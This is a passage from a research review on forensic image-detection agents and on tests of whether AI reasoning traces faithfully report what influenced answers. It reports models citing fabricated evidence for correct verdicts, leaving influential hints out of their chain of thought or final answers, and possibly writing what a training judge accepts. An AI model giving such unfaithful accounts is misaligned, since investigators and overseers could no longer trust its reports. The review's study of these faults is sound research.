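ForenAgent, built on the same small model, reached 89.5% and labelled 5% of genuine images as fake, compared with 22% for the tool-free version. Tools therefore don't always increase false positives, and can reduce them when the model has learned to read their output.

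The tools' share of the 9.8-point gap is harder to determine, because ForenAgent also learned from GPT-4.1's traces and went through reinforcement learning. After imitating those traces, but before reinforcement learning, it scored 81.4% with all its tools available, only 1.7 points above the tool-free model. Reinforcement learning added the other 8.1 points. When Zhang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning but dropped the reward for tool use, accuracy was 83.8%, so learning to use the tools well probably matters. The study lacks a comparison with a model that went through the same two stages without tools.

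In the same table, UnivFD, a conventional detector that uses features from the image encoder CLIP and writes no reasoning, did slightly better than ForenAgent at telling authentic images from fake ones. ForenAgent's lead in overall accuracy came from telling synthetic images from tampered ones. That distinction may matter less to an investigator who only wants to know whether a photograph is genuine.

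FABench's test fakes, however, come from the same generators as its training fakes. On SIDA-Test, a separate collection, UnivFD lost its advantage. Its accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 72.9% for the tool-free Qwen model and 83.1% for ForenAgent. ForenAgent's lead over the Qwen model was about as large as on FABench.

### Choosing among 22 tools

ATAR, which Tan and colleagues presented in September 2026, has 22 tools, so choosing well is harder. To learn which tools suit which forgeries, they ran all 22 on each forged training image and on its untouched original. They scored every resulting map by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered pixel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Then they took the difference:

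ΔAUC = AUC on the forged image − AUC on the original.

The subtraction keeps a tool from getting credit for highlighting the same patch of foliage in both versions. Such a tool hasn't detected the forgery, even if the forger edited that patch. The most useful tools varied widely between collections. Compression tests were the best choice for 75.7% of the images in one training set and 6.7% in another.

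Two copies of a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then produced example traces. The "student" copy examined each image without access to the answer, guided by a "teacher" copy that had the answer, including a mask of the altered region. The teacher indicated whether a crop had hit the target and recommended the tools with the best scores. When the student kept missing, the teacher gave more explicit hints and, as a last resort, revealed the location. When a crop showed nothing unusual, the student recorded that its idea had failed. ATAR, built on a much smaller model of the same family, was trained on about 41,000 of these traces.

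The examples therefore contain hypotheses, tests and revised conclusions, but a teacher with the answers steered them. When ATAR later writes that a tool result changed its conclusion, the text alone does not show whether the result caused the change or ATAR was repeating a pattern from its training.

Reinforcement learning followed, with a "tool curriculum". Early in training, software often replaced the tool that ATAR had requested with one known to work on that image. It also changed the tool's name in the trace, so the model continued as if it had asked for the replacement. The strength of this help was

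λ = (8 − *i*)/7 × 1/(1 + e^(α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *i* numbers the eight attempts at an image and *t* is the training step. At 0.7 or above, ATAR got one of the three best tools for the image. From 0.3 up to 0.7 it got one ranked fourth to seventh, and below 0.3 its own choice stood. The second factor shrinks as training goes on, so the help gradually disappears.

The reward for each attempt had four parts:

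r = 0.35*r*₁ + 0.35*r*₂ + 0.25*r*₃ + 0.05*r*_fmt.

The first reward, *r*₁, is for the right verdict. The second, *r*₂, is for how well ATAR named the altered regions, and *r*_fmt is for valid formatting. The reasoning-quality reward, *r*₃, averages three checks: whether ATAR chose a suitable tool or visual cue, whether its descriptions match the image or the tool's map, and whether the verdict follows from the evidence. A fixed rule decides whether a tool was suitable, and a language model judges most of the rest.

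Tan and colleagues then tested versions of ATAR with parts removed or changed. The results below are averages over six collections that ATAR had not trained on.

| Version of ATAR | Image-level F1 | Accuracy | Pixel-level F1 | Chose a top-three tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | .785 | .746 | .564 | 72.0% |
| No tools | .751 | .714 | .476 | – |
| Random tools | .726 | .694 | .426 | 4.5% |
| Imitation only | .743 | .711 | .468 | 41.8% |
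| No tool curriculum | .756 | .716 | .494 | 38.6% |
| Curriculum never withdrawn | .773 | .736 | .534 | 63.4% |
| No reasoning-quality reward | .779 | .740 | .551 | 70.4% |
| No reward for locating the forgery | .762 | .698 | .452 | 68.2% |
| One overall score as reward | .764 | .724 | .502 | 59.8% |

Image-level F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of "forged" verdicts that are right) with recall (*R*, the share of forgeries caught) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It does not count correctly identified authentic images, so a detector that calls everything forged still scores .667 on a test with equal numbers of forged and authentic images. F1 should therefore be read alongside accuracy. Without the reward for locating the forgery, F1 fell by 2.3 points but accuracy fell by 4.8, because ATAR called too many images forged.

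Tools raised ATAR's F1 from .751 to .785 and helped more with finding the altered region. Its base model scored .290 before any forensic training. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap between the base model and ATAR to the image encoder's weakness with low-level traces. But ATAR closed most of that gap without tools, so on these figures training accounts for far more of the improvement than tools do.

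ATAR did worse with randomly chosen tools than with no tools. Tan and colleagues found that it mistook irrelevant bright areas in the tools' maps for evidence and gave wrong verdicts with high confidence. The maps must have influenced the verdicts, because a model that ignored them would have done about as well as the version without tools. A trace that cites such a map may be faithful to what influenced the verdict, even if the map made the verdict worse. The full system also faces this risk, since it picked a tool outside the best three 28% of the time.

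It is unclear from the description of this experiment whether ATAR received random tools during training or only at test. If it received them only at test, after learning to rely on mostly good tools, the drop would show dependence on tools but would overstate the harm to an agent that had always worked with unreliable ones. If ATAR also trained with random tools, the result is more worrying, because the model never learned to disregard useless maps. The random condition may also have been unusually harsh, since a uniform draw from 22 tools would select one of the best three 13.6% of the time, but the reported rate was 4.5%. Experiments that swap tool results in general vision agents test dependence on tools more directly.

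### Right verdicts with invented evidence

Removing the reasoning-quality reward from ATAR lowered F1 only from .785 to .779, so the reward made little difference if judged by verdicts alone.

Tan and colleagues also checked ATAR's explanations for 200 images from the six test collections. They gave a language model each image, the right answer, the explanation and ATAR's tool maps, and had it look for fabricated claims. When ATAR correctly called an image forged, its explanation contained at least one fabricated claim in 7.2% of cases, compared with 21.6% when it was trained without the reasoning-quality reward. Across all 200 images, removing the reward raised the number of explanations with fabricated evidence from 23 (11.5%) to 55 (27.5%).

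The two versions of ATAR would score almost the same on a benchmark, but one gives invented evidence for correct forgery verdicts three times as often as the other. An accuracy score therefore doesn't measure whether the evidence in a trace is real. Much of what ATAR writes also seems to have little effect on its verdicts, since making the text far more accurate improved F1 by only 0.6 points. This inference is limited because an explanation may contain one invented claim alongside several real observations that did influence the verdict.

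Other systems did worse on the same audit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no tools, fabricated evidence for 34.8% of its correct forgery verdicts, and FakeShield, an earlier detector that writes explanations, did so for 29.2%.

One weakness in the measurement is that the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also judged ATAR's reasoning during training. ATAR may have learned partly to write what this judge accepts, which would make the reward look more effective than it is. Three people also rated 50 of the explanations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at between .74 and .86. The judge therefore probably doesn't account for the whole difference, but the exact size of the difference remains uncertain. The rates for correct forgery verdicts are also based on fewer than 200 cases, since the sample includes authentic images and wrong answers.

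### Tools without text

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of calling tools from the effect of writing about them, which neither ForenAgent nor ATAR does. They used ForgeryVCR, an agent that can zoom in and run three forensic tools: error-level analysis, a learned noise map and a frequency spectrum. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in four ways and measured its accuracy on eight test collections.

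| | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| Tools | 82.6% | 77.1% |

The untrained model scored 66.0%. Training without tools or written reasoning added 9.6 points, and tools added another 7.0. Written reasoning lowered accuracy both with and without tools. The most accurate version called its tools, processed the maps and gave a verdict without commentary, so an investigator would have an action log but almost no reasoning trace.

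Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because words can't capture faint patterns in pixels, so a model that has to describe them ends up inventing plausible details. But the way they made the training text suggests another explanation. A larger model wrote it while looking at images with the altered region marked in red, and was told not to mention the marking. They argue that it needed this help because even strong models can't see many of the artifacts unaided. If so, the larger model may have described flaws it couldn't see, and the smaller model may have learned to do the same. The experiment shows that training text made this way lowers accuracy, but text produced in other ways might not.

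Writing out the reasoning also reduced accuracy less on a broader test. When Wang and colleagues added a ninth collection, much larger than the others, the version that answered without written reasoning scored 82.4% and the version that wrote out its reasoning scored 80.7%.

A language model then checked the written traces and flagged 9,881 of 25,588 as containing hallucinations. On those images, the writing version was right 51.1% of the time and the silent version 61.4%. This comparison favours the silent version, because the images were selected for errors in the writing version's text. The silent version was right and the writing version wrong on 35.2% of the images, but the two accuracy figures imply that the reverse was true on about 25%.

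How an agent used its tools mattered as much as having them. When ForgeryVCR had to run every tool in an arbitrary order, its accuracy was 75.5%, about the same as with no tools. With only the zoom tool, it scored 69.8%, worse than with none. Choosing tools at random gave 78.3%, better than no tools, unlike in ATAR. This is probably because Wang and colleagues had already cut eight candidate filters to the three most useful, so a random pick was rarely bad.

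Their reward also shows why a tool call in a trace is weak evidence that the agent needed the tool. For an authentic image, a correct verdict earned 1.0 point without a tool call and 1.5 points with one, even if the tool made no difference.

### Written rationales in a detector without tool calls

Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, studied the same question in a system that is not an agent. Their system passes features from a specialist deepfake detector and a general image encoder directly into a language model, which answers yes or no without running tools turn by turn.

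They trained it on faces from one source and tested it on faces from another. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image. The specialist alone reached an AUC of 89.85%, and the language model with only its general encoder reached 76.22%. With both sets of features, the language model reached 93.32%. Most of the gain thus came from combining two kinds of visual information.

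Hopf and colleagues then trained the model to write a rationale before its answer, rewarding only the right label and the right format. The average AUC rose by 0.18 points to 93.50%, and the tuned model beat its untuned counterpart in five of six runs. The gain is not conclusive, because results varied by about 0.4 points between runs. In a control, the model gave its answer before its rationale and scored 93.23%. Writing the rationale first may have helped the model learn, but this difference is also smaller than the variation between runs.

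The 93.50% AUC comes from a model that learned to write rationales but answered the test directly. When it wrote a rationale before each test answer, AUC fell to 81.63%. Hopf and colleagues explain that after writing an explanation, the model is almost always close to 0% or 100% certain. AUC depends on ranking images by degree of suspicion, which is hard when most scores are nearly the same as many others. Some of the fall may therefore reflect less finely graded scores rather than more wrong verdicts.

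The rationales had some connection to the decisions. For 50 correct verdicts, Hopf and colleagues covered the part of the image that the rationale mentioned and, separately, a comparable part that it did not. Covering the mentioned part produced a 45% larger error than covering the other part. A rationale can therefore identify part of an image that affects the model's verdict, even when writing the rationale does not improve accuracy.

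Written analysis seems to help one newer agent, *EvoGuard* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). During training, the agent was penalised if it wrote too little analysis before calling a tool or concluding. Without this penalty, its average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.3%. EvoGuard's tools are complete detectors that return scores or written opinions, so the agent mostly uses writing to weigh their verdicts against each other. Language may suit that task better than describing noise in pixels, which would explain why this result differs from ForgeryVCR's, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

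### Unfamiliar forgeries and conflicting detectors

Forgery methods change quickly, so accuracy on familiar fakes is weak evidence of accuracy in casework. ATAR was not trained on fully AI-generated images, yet it reached an average F1 of .870 on images from five generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no forensic training or tools, scored .844 on the same test, so the specialised agent had only a small advantage there.

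ForgeryVCR's accuracy varied much more. It reached 91.8% on a collection closely related to its training data and 69.1% on Korus, a set of realistic manipulations. Its overall lead over conventional detectors also depends on how Wang and colleagues scored them. Many of those detectors produce a map of suspicious pixels, and the researchers counted an image as forged if even one pixel crossed a fixed threshold. Three of the detectors scored about 50% because they labeled nearly every image as forged. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of images might have narrowed the gap.

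EvoGuard addresses new forgeries by making detectors replaceable. Its agent reads a short profile of each detector's strengths and weaknesses, picks some to run, and may run others if the results conflict. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three collections meant to resemble images found online, including one with images from thousands of generators. With three detectors, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and on fake images) was 80.7%, compared with 75.8% for the best of those detectors on its own.

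They then added a fourth, newer detector, MIRROR, which scored 92.0% by itself. EvoGuard reached 92.7% with all four detectors, and 92.0% when it could consult only one per image. Nearly all of the improvement came from having MIRROR, and consulting several detectors over several turns added less than one percentage point. A weighted vote among the four scored 91.1%. Before reinforcement learning, the same agent with the same four detectors scored 76.2%, so using MIRROR alone would have been much more accurate.

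Even the trained agent's extra detections came with more false positives. Averaged over the three collections, MIRROR alone flagged 5.3% of real images and caught 89.2% of fakes, while EvoGuard with four detectors flagged 7.0% and caught 92.4%. With the original three detectors, EvoGuard wrongly flagged 24.7% of real images, compared with 17.8% for the best of those detectors alone.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the agent detectors it had never seen in training, with only a brief description of each, and its accuracy rose without retraining. They acknowledge that the agent is still limited by its detectors and that its reasoning may be misled if all of them fail on an image.

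## Checks on whether the stated evidence is really there

An agent can correctly identify a forged photograph but cite made-up evidence, as ATAR did in 7.2% of its correct forgery verdicts. To find such cases, researchers have to grade the explanation separately from the verdict. They compare it with a reference text, have a second model judge it, or ask people to rate it. The faults a grader can catch depend largely on the material provided.

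### One forged photograph, three justifications

Suppose someone did paste the man in beside the van, leaving a bright fringe along his left sleeve. The van's rear wheel is also blurred, but only because the van was rolling. Three agents answer "forged". One cites the fringe on the sleeve. Another cites a bright fringe on his collar that isn't there. The third cites the blurred wheel, which is real but unrelated to the pasted figure. The reference text mentions only the sleeve.

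| Grading method | What the grader receives | Sleeve (real) | Collar (invented) | Wheel (real, irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording | Explanation and reference text | High score | High score | Low score |
| Matching of individual claims | Explanation and reference text | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Model or person as judge | Explanation, image and true label | Passes | Fails if the judge looks closely | May well pass |
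| The same judge with a map of the altered area | All of these and the map | Passes | Fails if the judge looks closely | Fails |

The claim about the wheel scores poorly against the reference text because the reference doesn't mention the wheel, but so would a claim about a genuine flaw that the reference's writer overlooked. A judge with the image can confirm that the wheel is blurred, but a judge who already knows that the photograph is forged may too easily accept the blur as a sign of forgery. A map of the altered area reveals the mistake, because the wheel lies outside that area. The map doesn't help with the collar, which lies inside the pasted figure.

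If an agent cites a tool result, such as a missing noise pattern, the grader also needs the tool's output. Tan and colleagues' judge had that output. The audits described below covered systems that ran no forensic tools, so the graders worked from the image or from text alone.

*Look Before You Judge* (2026) suggests that claims like the fringe on the collar arise because a model has learned which flaws usually accompany fakes and can describe one without finding it in the image. It proposes that the model first pick out suspicious regions, then inspect each one before giving a verdict.

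The explanation that cites the sleeve would pass under all these methods, but none of them could establish that it is faithful. The agent may have answered "forged" because of the file's compression and mentioned the fringe only because it was easy to describe.

### Matching a reference text

Older similarity measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms count as well. A high score shows that an explanation resembles a reference text, which is at best indirect evidence that the explanation is grounded.

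Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, describe a competition that scored verdicts and explanations on 200,000 images. They show that BERTScore can fail to detect when an explanation blames the wrong object, or names the right object but gives the wrong evidence. They therefore had a language model extract the claims from each explanation and from its reference. The evidence score for each image is an F1 score, in which precision is the share of submitted claims that the reference supports and recall is the share of reference claims that the submission covers. If the reference supports two of an explanation's five claims, and the explanation covers two of the reference's five claims, the score is 0.40.

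The five finalists' average evidence scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.42. Their BERTScores for the same explanations ranged only from 0.696 to 0.706, and the team with the lowest evidence score had the third-highest BERTScore. The team with the most accurate detector finished second overall because its explanations matched the references less well than the winner's.

The references also have a weakness, because a model wrote them. The prompt published in *XPlainVerse* (2026), the collection behind the competition, included information about what the edit had changed, with instructions to write as if the model "ONLY saw the generated image" and to leave out anything not visible there. The model still had information about where to look, much like the model that wrote ForgeryVCR's training text. A low evidence score may therefore mean that a system missed the evidence, that it found different evidence,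 or that the reference describes something nobody could detect unaided.

### A general model as judge

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Before Reasoning*, used GPT-4o to grade explanations without a reference text. GPT-4o received the image, its true label and the explanation, and scored the explanation from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Forensic-Chat is their own system, and FakeVLM is an earlier model trained to detect generated images.

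| System | Correct verdict | Specificity | Logical consistency | Factual accuracy | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 4.09 | 1.69 | 2.65 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 2.94 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.87 | 4.03 | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.16 |
| Forensic-Chat | 4.54 | 3.95 | 4.40 | 3.82 | 4.42 |

FakeVLM usually reached the right verdict but explained it badly. Lin and colleagues found that it gave nearly identical answers to different questions, and that it wrote about signs of forgery even when they asked only for a description of the picture. Such text shows that a model has learned the vocabulary of forensics, but it is poor evidence that the model found anything in the image.

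The scores are hard to interpret because the judge could give no more than 2 on any dimension when the verdict was wrong. A model that mistook a fake for a real photograph but described its shadows accurately would still score badly for factual accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Forensic-Chat on specificity and factual accuracy even though it was wrong more often, so its lead on both would probably have been larger without the penalty.

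All 800 images in the test were fake, so a model that finds fault with every picture would not be penalized. The test also can't measure how often a model invents flaws in authentic photographs, where they could cause false positives.

Lin and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's grades with people's. GPT-4o also did poorly when it took the test itself. When grading, it is given the true label, so it doesn't need to recognise the forgery, but it still has to see whether a particular flaw is present. If it can't, it may accept any flaw that would be typical of a fake.

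### A judge built for deepfake explanations

In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised judge and compared it with people. Six annotators examined images they knew to be fake, chose visible cues from a fixed list, drew boxes around the affected areas and described the flaws. GPT-4o-mini turned these notes into reference answers with the top grade of 5. Another model then wrote four progressively worse versions of each answer, and an evaluator sent back those that didn't fit their intended grade. The judge, DeepfakeJudge, learned to predict the grade from the image, the true label and the explanation.

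The larger version of DeepfakeJudge agreed with people 98.9% of the time when choosing the better of two explanations. That figure is inflated because the test excluded explanations that people found hard to judge. Two annotators compared 100 pairs and agreed on 90, and Kuckreja and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators agreed. When the annotators graded single explanations from 1 to 5, they gave the same grade in 67 of 100 cases, and again only those cases stayed in the test.

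Qwen3-VL-235B, a large general model without this training, agreed with people on 99.4% of the pairs. There were so few pairs that the difference from DeepfakeJudge is less than one pair. The special training helped more with exact grades, where DeepfakeJudge's typical error was 0.50 and the general model's was 1.26.

Knowing the true label also makes the judge's task easier. The instructions for the worse versions reserved wrong verdicts for the lowest grades, so the judge can recognise many bad explanations without looking at the evidence in them. Kuckreja and colleagues note that DeepfakeJudge gave higher grades to models that detected fakes more accurately, and they count this in its favour, but its training would tend to produce that pattern anyway.

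Hindsight affected some of the model answers too. In one, the evidence that a photograph was edited is that a man looks straight ahead instead of lowering his eyes, in a scene that suggests remorse. The annotators had the editing software's instructions, so the gaze may well be what the software changed. But a reader who had never seen the original would have no reason to find it suspicious. The answer is grounded but weak as evidence, even though it is used as an example of a perfect explanation.

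A judge can also learn to reward a style. To prevent this, Kuckreja and colleagues had each training text paraphrased several times. Without the paraphrases, the typical error of their smaller judge doubled from 0.69 to 1.39. Paraphrasing can't remove a preference for familiar forensic cues, though, because the paraphrases had to keep every cue. The evaluator's instructions even describe the list of cues as authoritative and require penalties for cues outside it. The list covers shadows, reflections, edges and similar visible features, but not compression history or sensor noise, so an agent that correctly reported a JPEG ghost might lose marks for it.

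In one published example, the judge gave a 5 to a description of a manipulated face, and its stated reason repeated the definition of a 5 from its instructions without mentioning anything in the picture. The worse versions of explanations in the training data often changed the verdict, the tone and several details at once, so a judge can grade them correctly without checking any single claim against the image. A good test would take a sound explanation, change the location of the stated flaw, for example from the sleeve to the collar, and see whether the grade falls.

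### People as auditors

Human raters can look at the image, but what their ratings measure depends on what researchers ask them. In the study by Kuckreja and colleagues, ten participants chose the explanation they thought best on qualities that included clarity and usefulness, which mainly measures plausibility. In *Omni-Fake*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten experts rate explanations of images, audio and video for factual correctness and for usefulness to auditors without forensic training. Average ratings ranged from 4.21 to 4.52 out of 5 depending on the medium. Each average combines both qualities, so it doesn't show how often the stated evidence was really there.

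Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, looked for invented evidence. They asked six multimodal models about ten faces, five authentic and five generated, and repeated each question five times. One researcher compared the explanations with the images and found no case of a model reporting distortions that did not exist, although earlier work had found such cases. Salamon and colleagues suggest that the models engage in "genuine forensic reasoning".

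The audit is too narrow to support that conclusion. It counted an explanation as a hallucination only if the verdict was correct. Of the 288 answers, 81 had the wrong verdict and went into a separate category, although a model that calls a real face fake has to cite some flaw. Salamon and colleagues describe the reasoning in these answers as coherent, but coherent reasoning can still cite evidence that isn't in the picture. The answers also cover only ten pictures, and the authors acknowledge that relying on a single auditor risks confirmation bias.

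Fabrication rates from different audits can't be compared directly, partly because auditors apply different standards. Tan and colleagues found invented evidence in 34.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct forgery verdicts, whereas Salamon and colleagues found none in 37 correct answers from a Gemini 2.5 model. Tan and colleagues' judge looked for any fabricated claim, while Salamon and colleagues' human auditor decided whether the explanation as a whole cited correct cues. The audits also used different images, altered photographs in one and portraits in the other.

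Salamon and colleagues also tested whether Gemini relies on a shortcut, the small star-shaped logo on pictures made through its web interface. Gemini recognised all of these pictures as generated, but only 90% of them after the researchers cropped out the logo, so its verdict probably depended on the logo for some of them. An explanation that mentioned only blurred hair could be accurate and still leave out the logo. The audit could not detect such an omission because it used pictures without the logo.

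In a further test, the researchers cropped out the logo and also passed the pictures through another image generator to disrupt Gemini's invisible watermark. Detection returned to 100%. They conclude that Gemini can recognise its own pictures from structural flaws alone. But the second generator may have added its own flaws, so the result provides little evidence about the original pictures.

### Better explanations with the same verdicts

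Li and colleagues report that removing the explanation-related rewards from the training of their detector, Omni-Fake-R1, made its explanations much less similar to the reference texts but left detection almost unchanged. ATAR also gave worse explanations but nearly the same verdicts when trained without its reasoning-quality reward.

The Omni-Fake result is the weaker of the two. Li and colleagues report it in one sentence without figures. Their published reward formula covers the output format, the label, the location of the altered region and the timing of altered intervals, but not explanations, so it is unclear what they removed. They also infer that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the explanations and not the labels, but in their own comparison, reinforcement learning as a whole raised accuracy from 87.8% to 91.9% on images and from 83.4% to 89.8% on videos.

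*MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (Filippov, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, placed third among the finalists, in which the explanation cannot influence the verdict because it is written afterwards. A detector without a language model first decides whether the image is real or fake. Its label then selects one of two text generators, one trained to explain fakes and the other to explain real images, and the selected generator receives the image and writes the explanation.

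The explanation can't have influenced the verdict, and the generator gets no information about what the detector relied on. The generator and the detector may still often point to the same places, because Filippov and colleagues trained the detector partly on regions named in the reference explanations. The system's evidence score was 0.39, against 0.42 for the winner, and the scoring doesn't check whether the explanation is connected to the verdict.

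The detector labeled 93.5% of the test images correctly. For the other 13,000 or so, the wrong label selected the wrong explanation generator, so an authentic photograph labeled as fake was explained by a model trained only to describe what is wrong with fakes.

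## Tests of whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced it

Comparing an explanation with the photograph can't show whether the explanation omits something that influenced the model, such as the logo that probably helped Gemini recognise some of its own pictures. Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence themselves, so they know what the reasoning should mention.

### The hint test

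Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions and language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 questions from two collections of exam-style questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Young counted the hint as an influence if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. The mention rate is then

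mention rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Suppose a model sees 100 questions with hints and switches to the hinted answer on 20 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 5 of those 20 cases, the mention rate is 25%. The other 80 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answer, so there was no influence to report. In Young's study, hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%).

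Some of these switches may be due to chance. Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, and a random switch to one of the three other options would land on the hinted one a third of the time. The test would then wrongly count the hint as an unacknowledged influence. Young set the models to minimise randomness but ran no comparison with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint.

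### Results from 2023 to 2025

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the correct option always appeared in the same position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

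In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested instead whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. On logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the reasoning, yet writing it out raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

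Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate that the reasoning was complete.

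### Mentioning a hint and acknowledging its influence

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. This doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. The model may also have changed.

Changing only how answers are judged can change the result a great deal. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 answers in several ways. One method searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

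| What the hint said | Answers moved | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted database | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
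| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the professor hint, the phrase search and panel found an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude found none, while the reverse happened only twice. A model might write that a professor favours C, say it will check for itself, argue for C and answer C. Its text mentions the professor but presents the answer as its own finding. A reader who wants to know whether a hint influenced the answer needs Claude's stricter standard, though Young had no human ratings to show how well Claude applied it.

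The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when phrase search and the panel judged the text (98.9%), but seventh when Claude did (68.3%). Mention rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies judged the text in the same way.

Results also depend on which text researchers examine. Many models write their reasoning in a separate channel before giving the user a final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning in any case. If a forensic agent files only its closing report, the only passage that revealed an outside influence could be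 lost.

### Asking models to report hints

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether instructions can make models disclose more, using 9,154 trials across 11 models. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This percentage includes all the trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't a mention rate in Young's sense. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%).

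Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out of their reasoning. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it. Mehta acknowledges that the follow-up question itself may have prompted the answer.

An explicit instruction to look for hints and report them raised the acknowledgment rate to 100% in the main experiment. It also seemed to produce false reports, since the models "acknowledged" hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. That figure may be too high because Mehta detected acknowledgments by searching for words including "hint" and "metadata", so a reply saying the model had found no hints could have counted as a false report. The 100% figure has the same weakness.

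In another experiment, accuracy was 43.6% without the instruction and 27.7% with it, while the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing attention to the hint may have made it more persuasive. But Mehta didn't use matched questions across conditions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

### Removing objects from photographs

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* has the tests closest to image forensics. It uses an editing model to remove an object from each photograph instead of adding a hint. Eight multimodal models answered the same question about each original and its edited copy. When the removal changed a model's answer, the model's step-by-step reasoning mentioned the object in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

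The same data can give a much higher score under another measure. On one question set, Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer for 402 of 2,841 pairs of images and mentioned the removed object in 209 of those cases, a mention rate of 52%. A second measure in the study also counts a pair as a pass if the answer did not change, which raises the model's score to 93%.

A control experiment suggests that the mention rates may understate how often the model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. When the editing model reproduced 500 photographs without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B still changed its step-by-step answer on 8.0% of them, compared with 13.8% when an object was removed. Many of the changed answers in the main test may therefore have had nothing to do with the missing object, and in those cases the reasoning should not be expected to mention it.

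For all eight models, explanations written after the answer reflected the objects that had influenced the answer more closely than reasoning written before it. So explaining a decision afterwards, a practice Tan and colleagues criticise, may sometimes describe the decision better than reasoning written beforehand.

Earlier studies that planted misleading cues in images and in text, including one by Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), found that multimodal models mention the text cues more often than the visual ones. So a trace may be more likely to mention a suggestive caption than a suggestive mark in the image.

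### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of a model. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- each step matters to the answer
- the answer depends on the steps
- the steps disclose every critical cause
- the steps meet proper standards of reasoning

A model may reason badly and report it accurately, so these tests don't strictly require sound reasoning. A reasoning chain that leaves out an influential hint fails the disclosure condition, and possibly others. Researchers can also look for explanations by studying the activity inside a model directly.

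Besides hint tests, Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Measurements inside the model showed that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the fact that these models run many computations in parallel, while a paragraph of text can follow only one line of argument.

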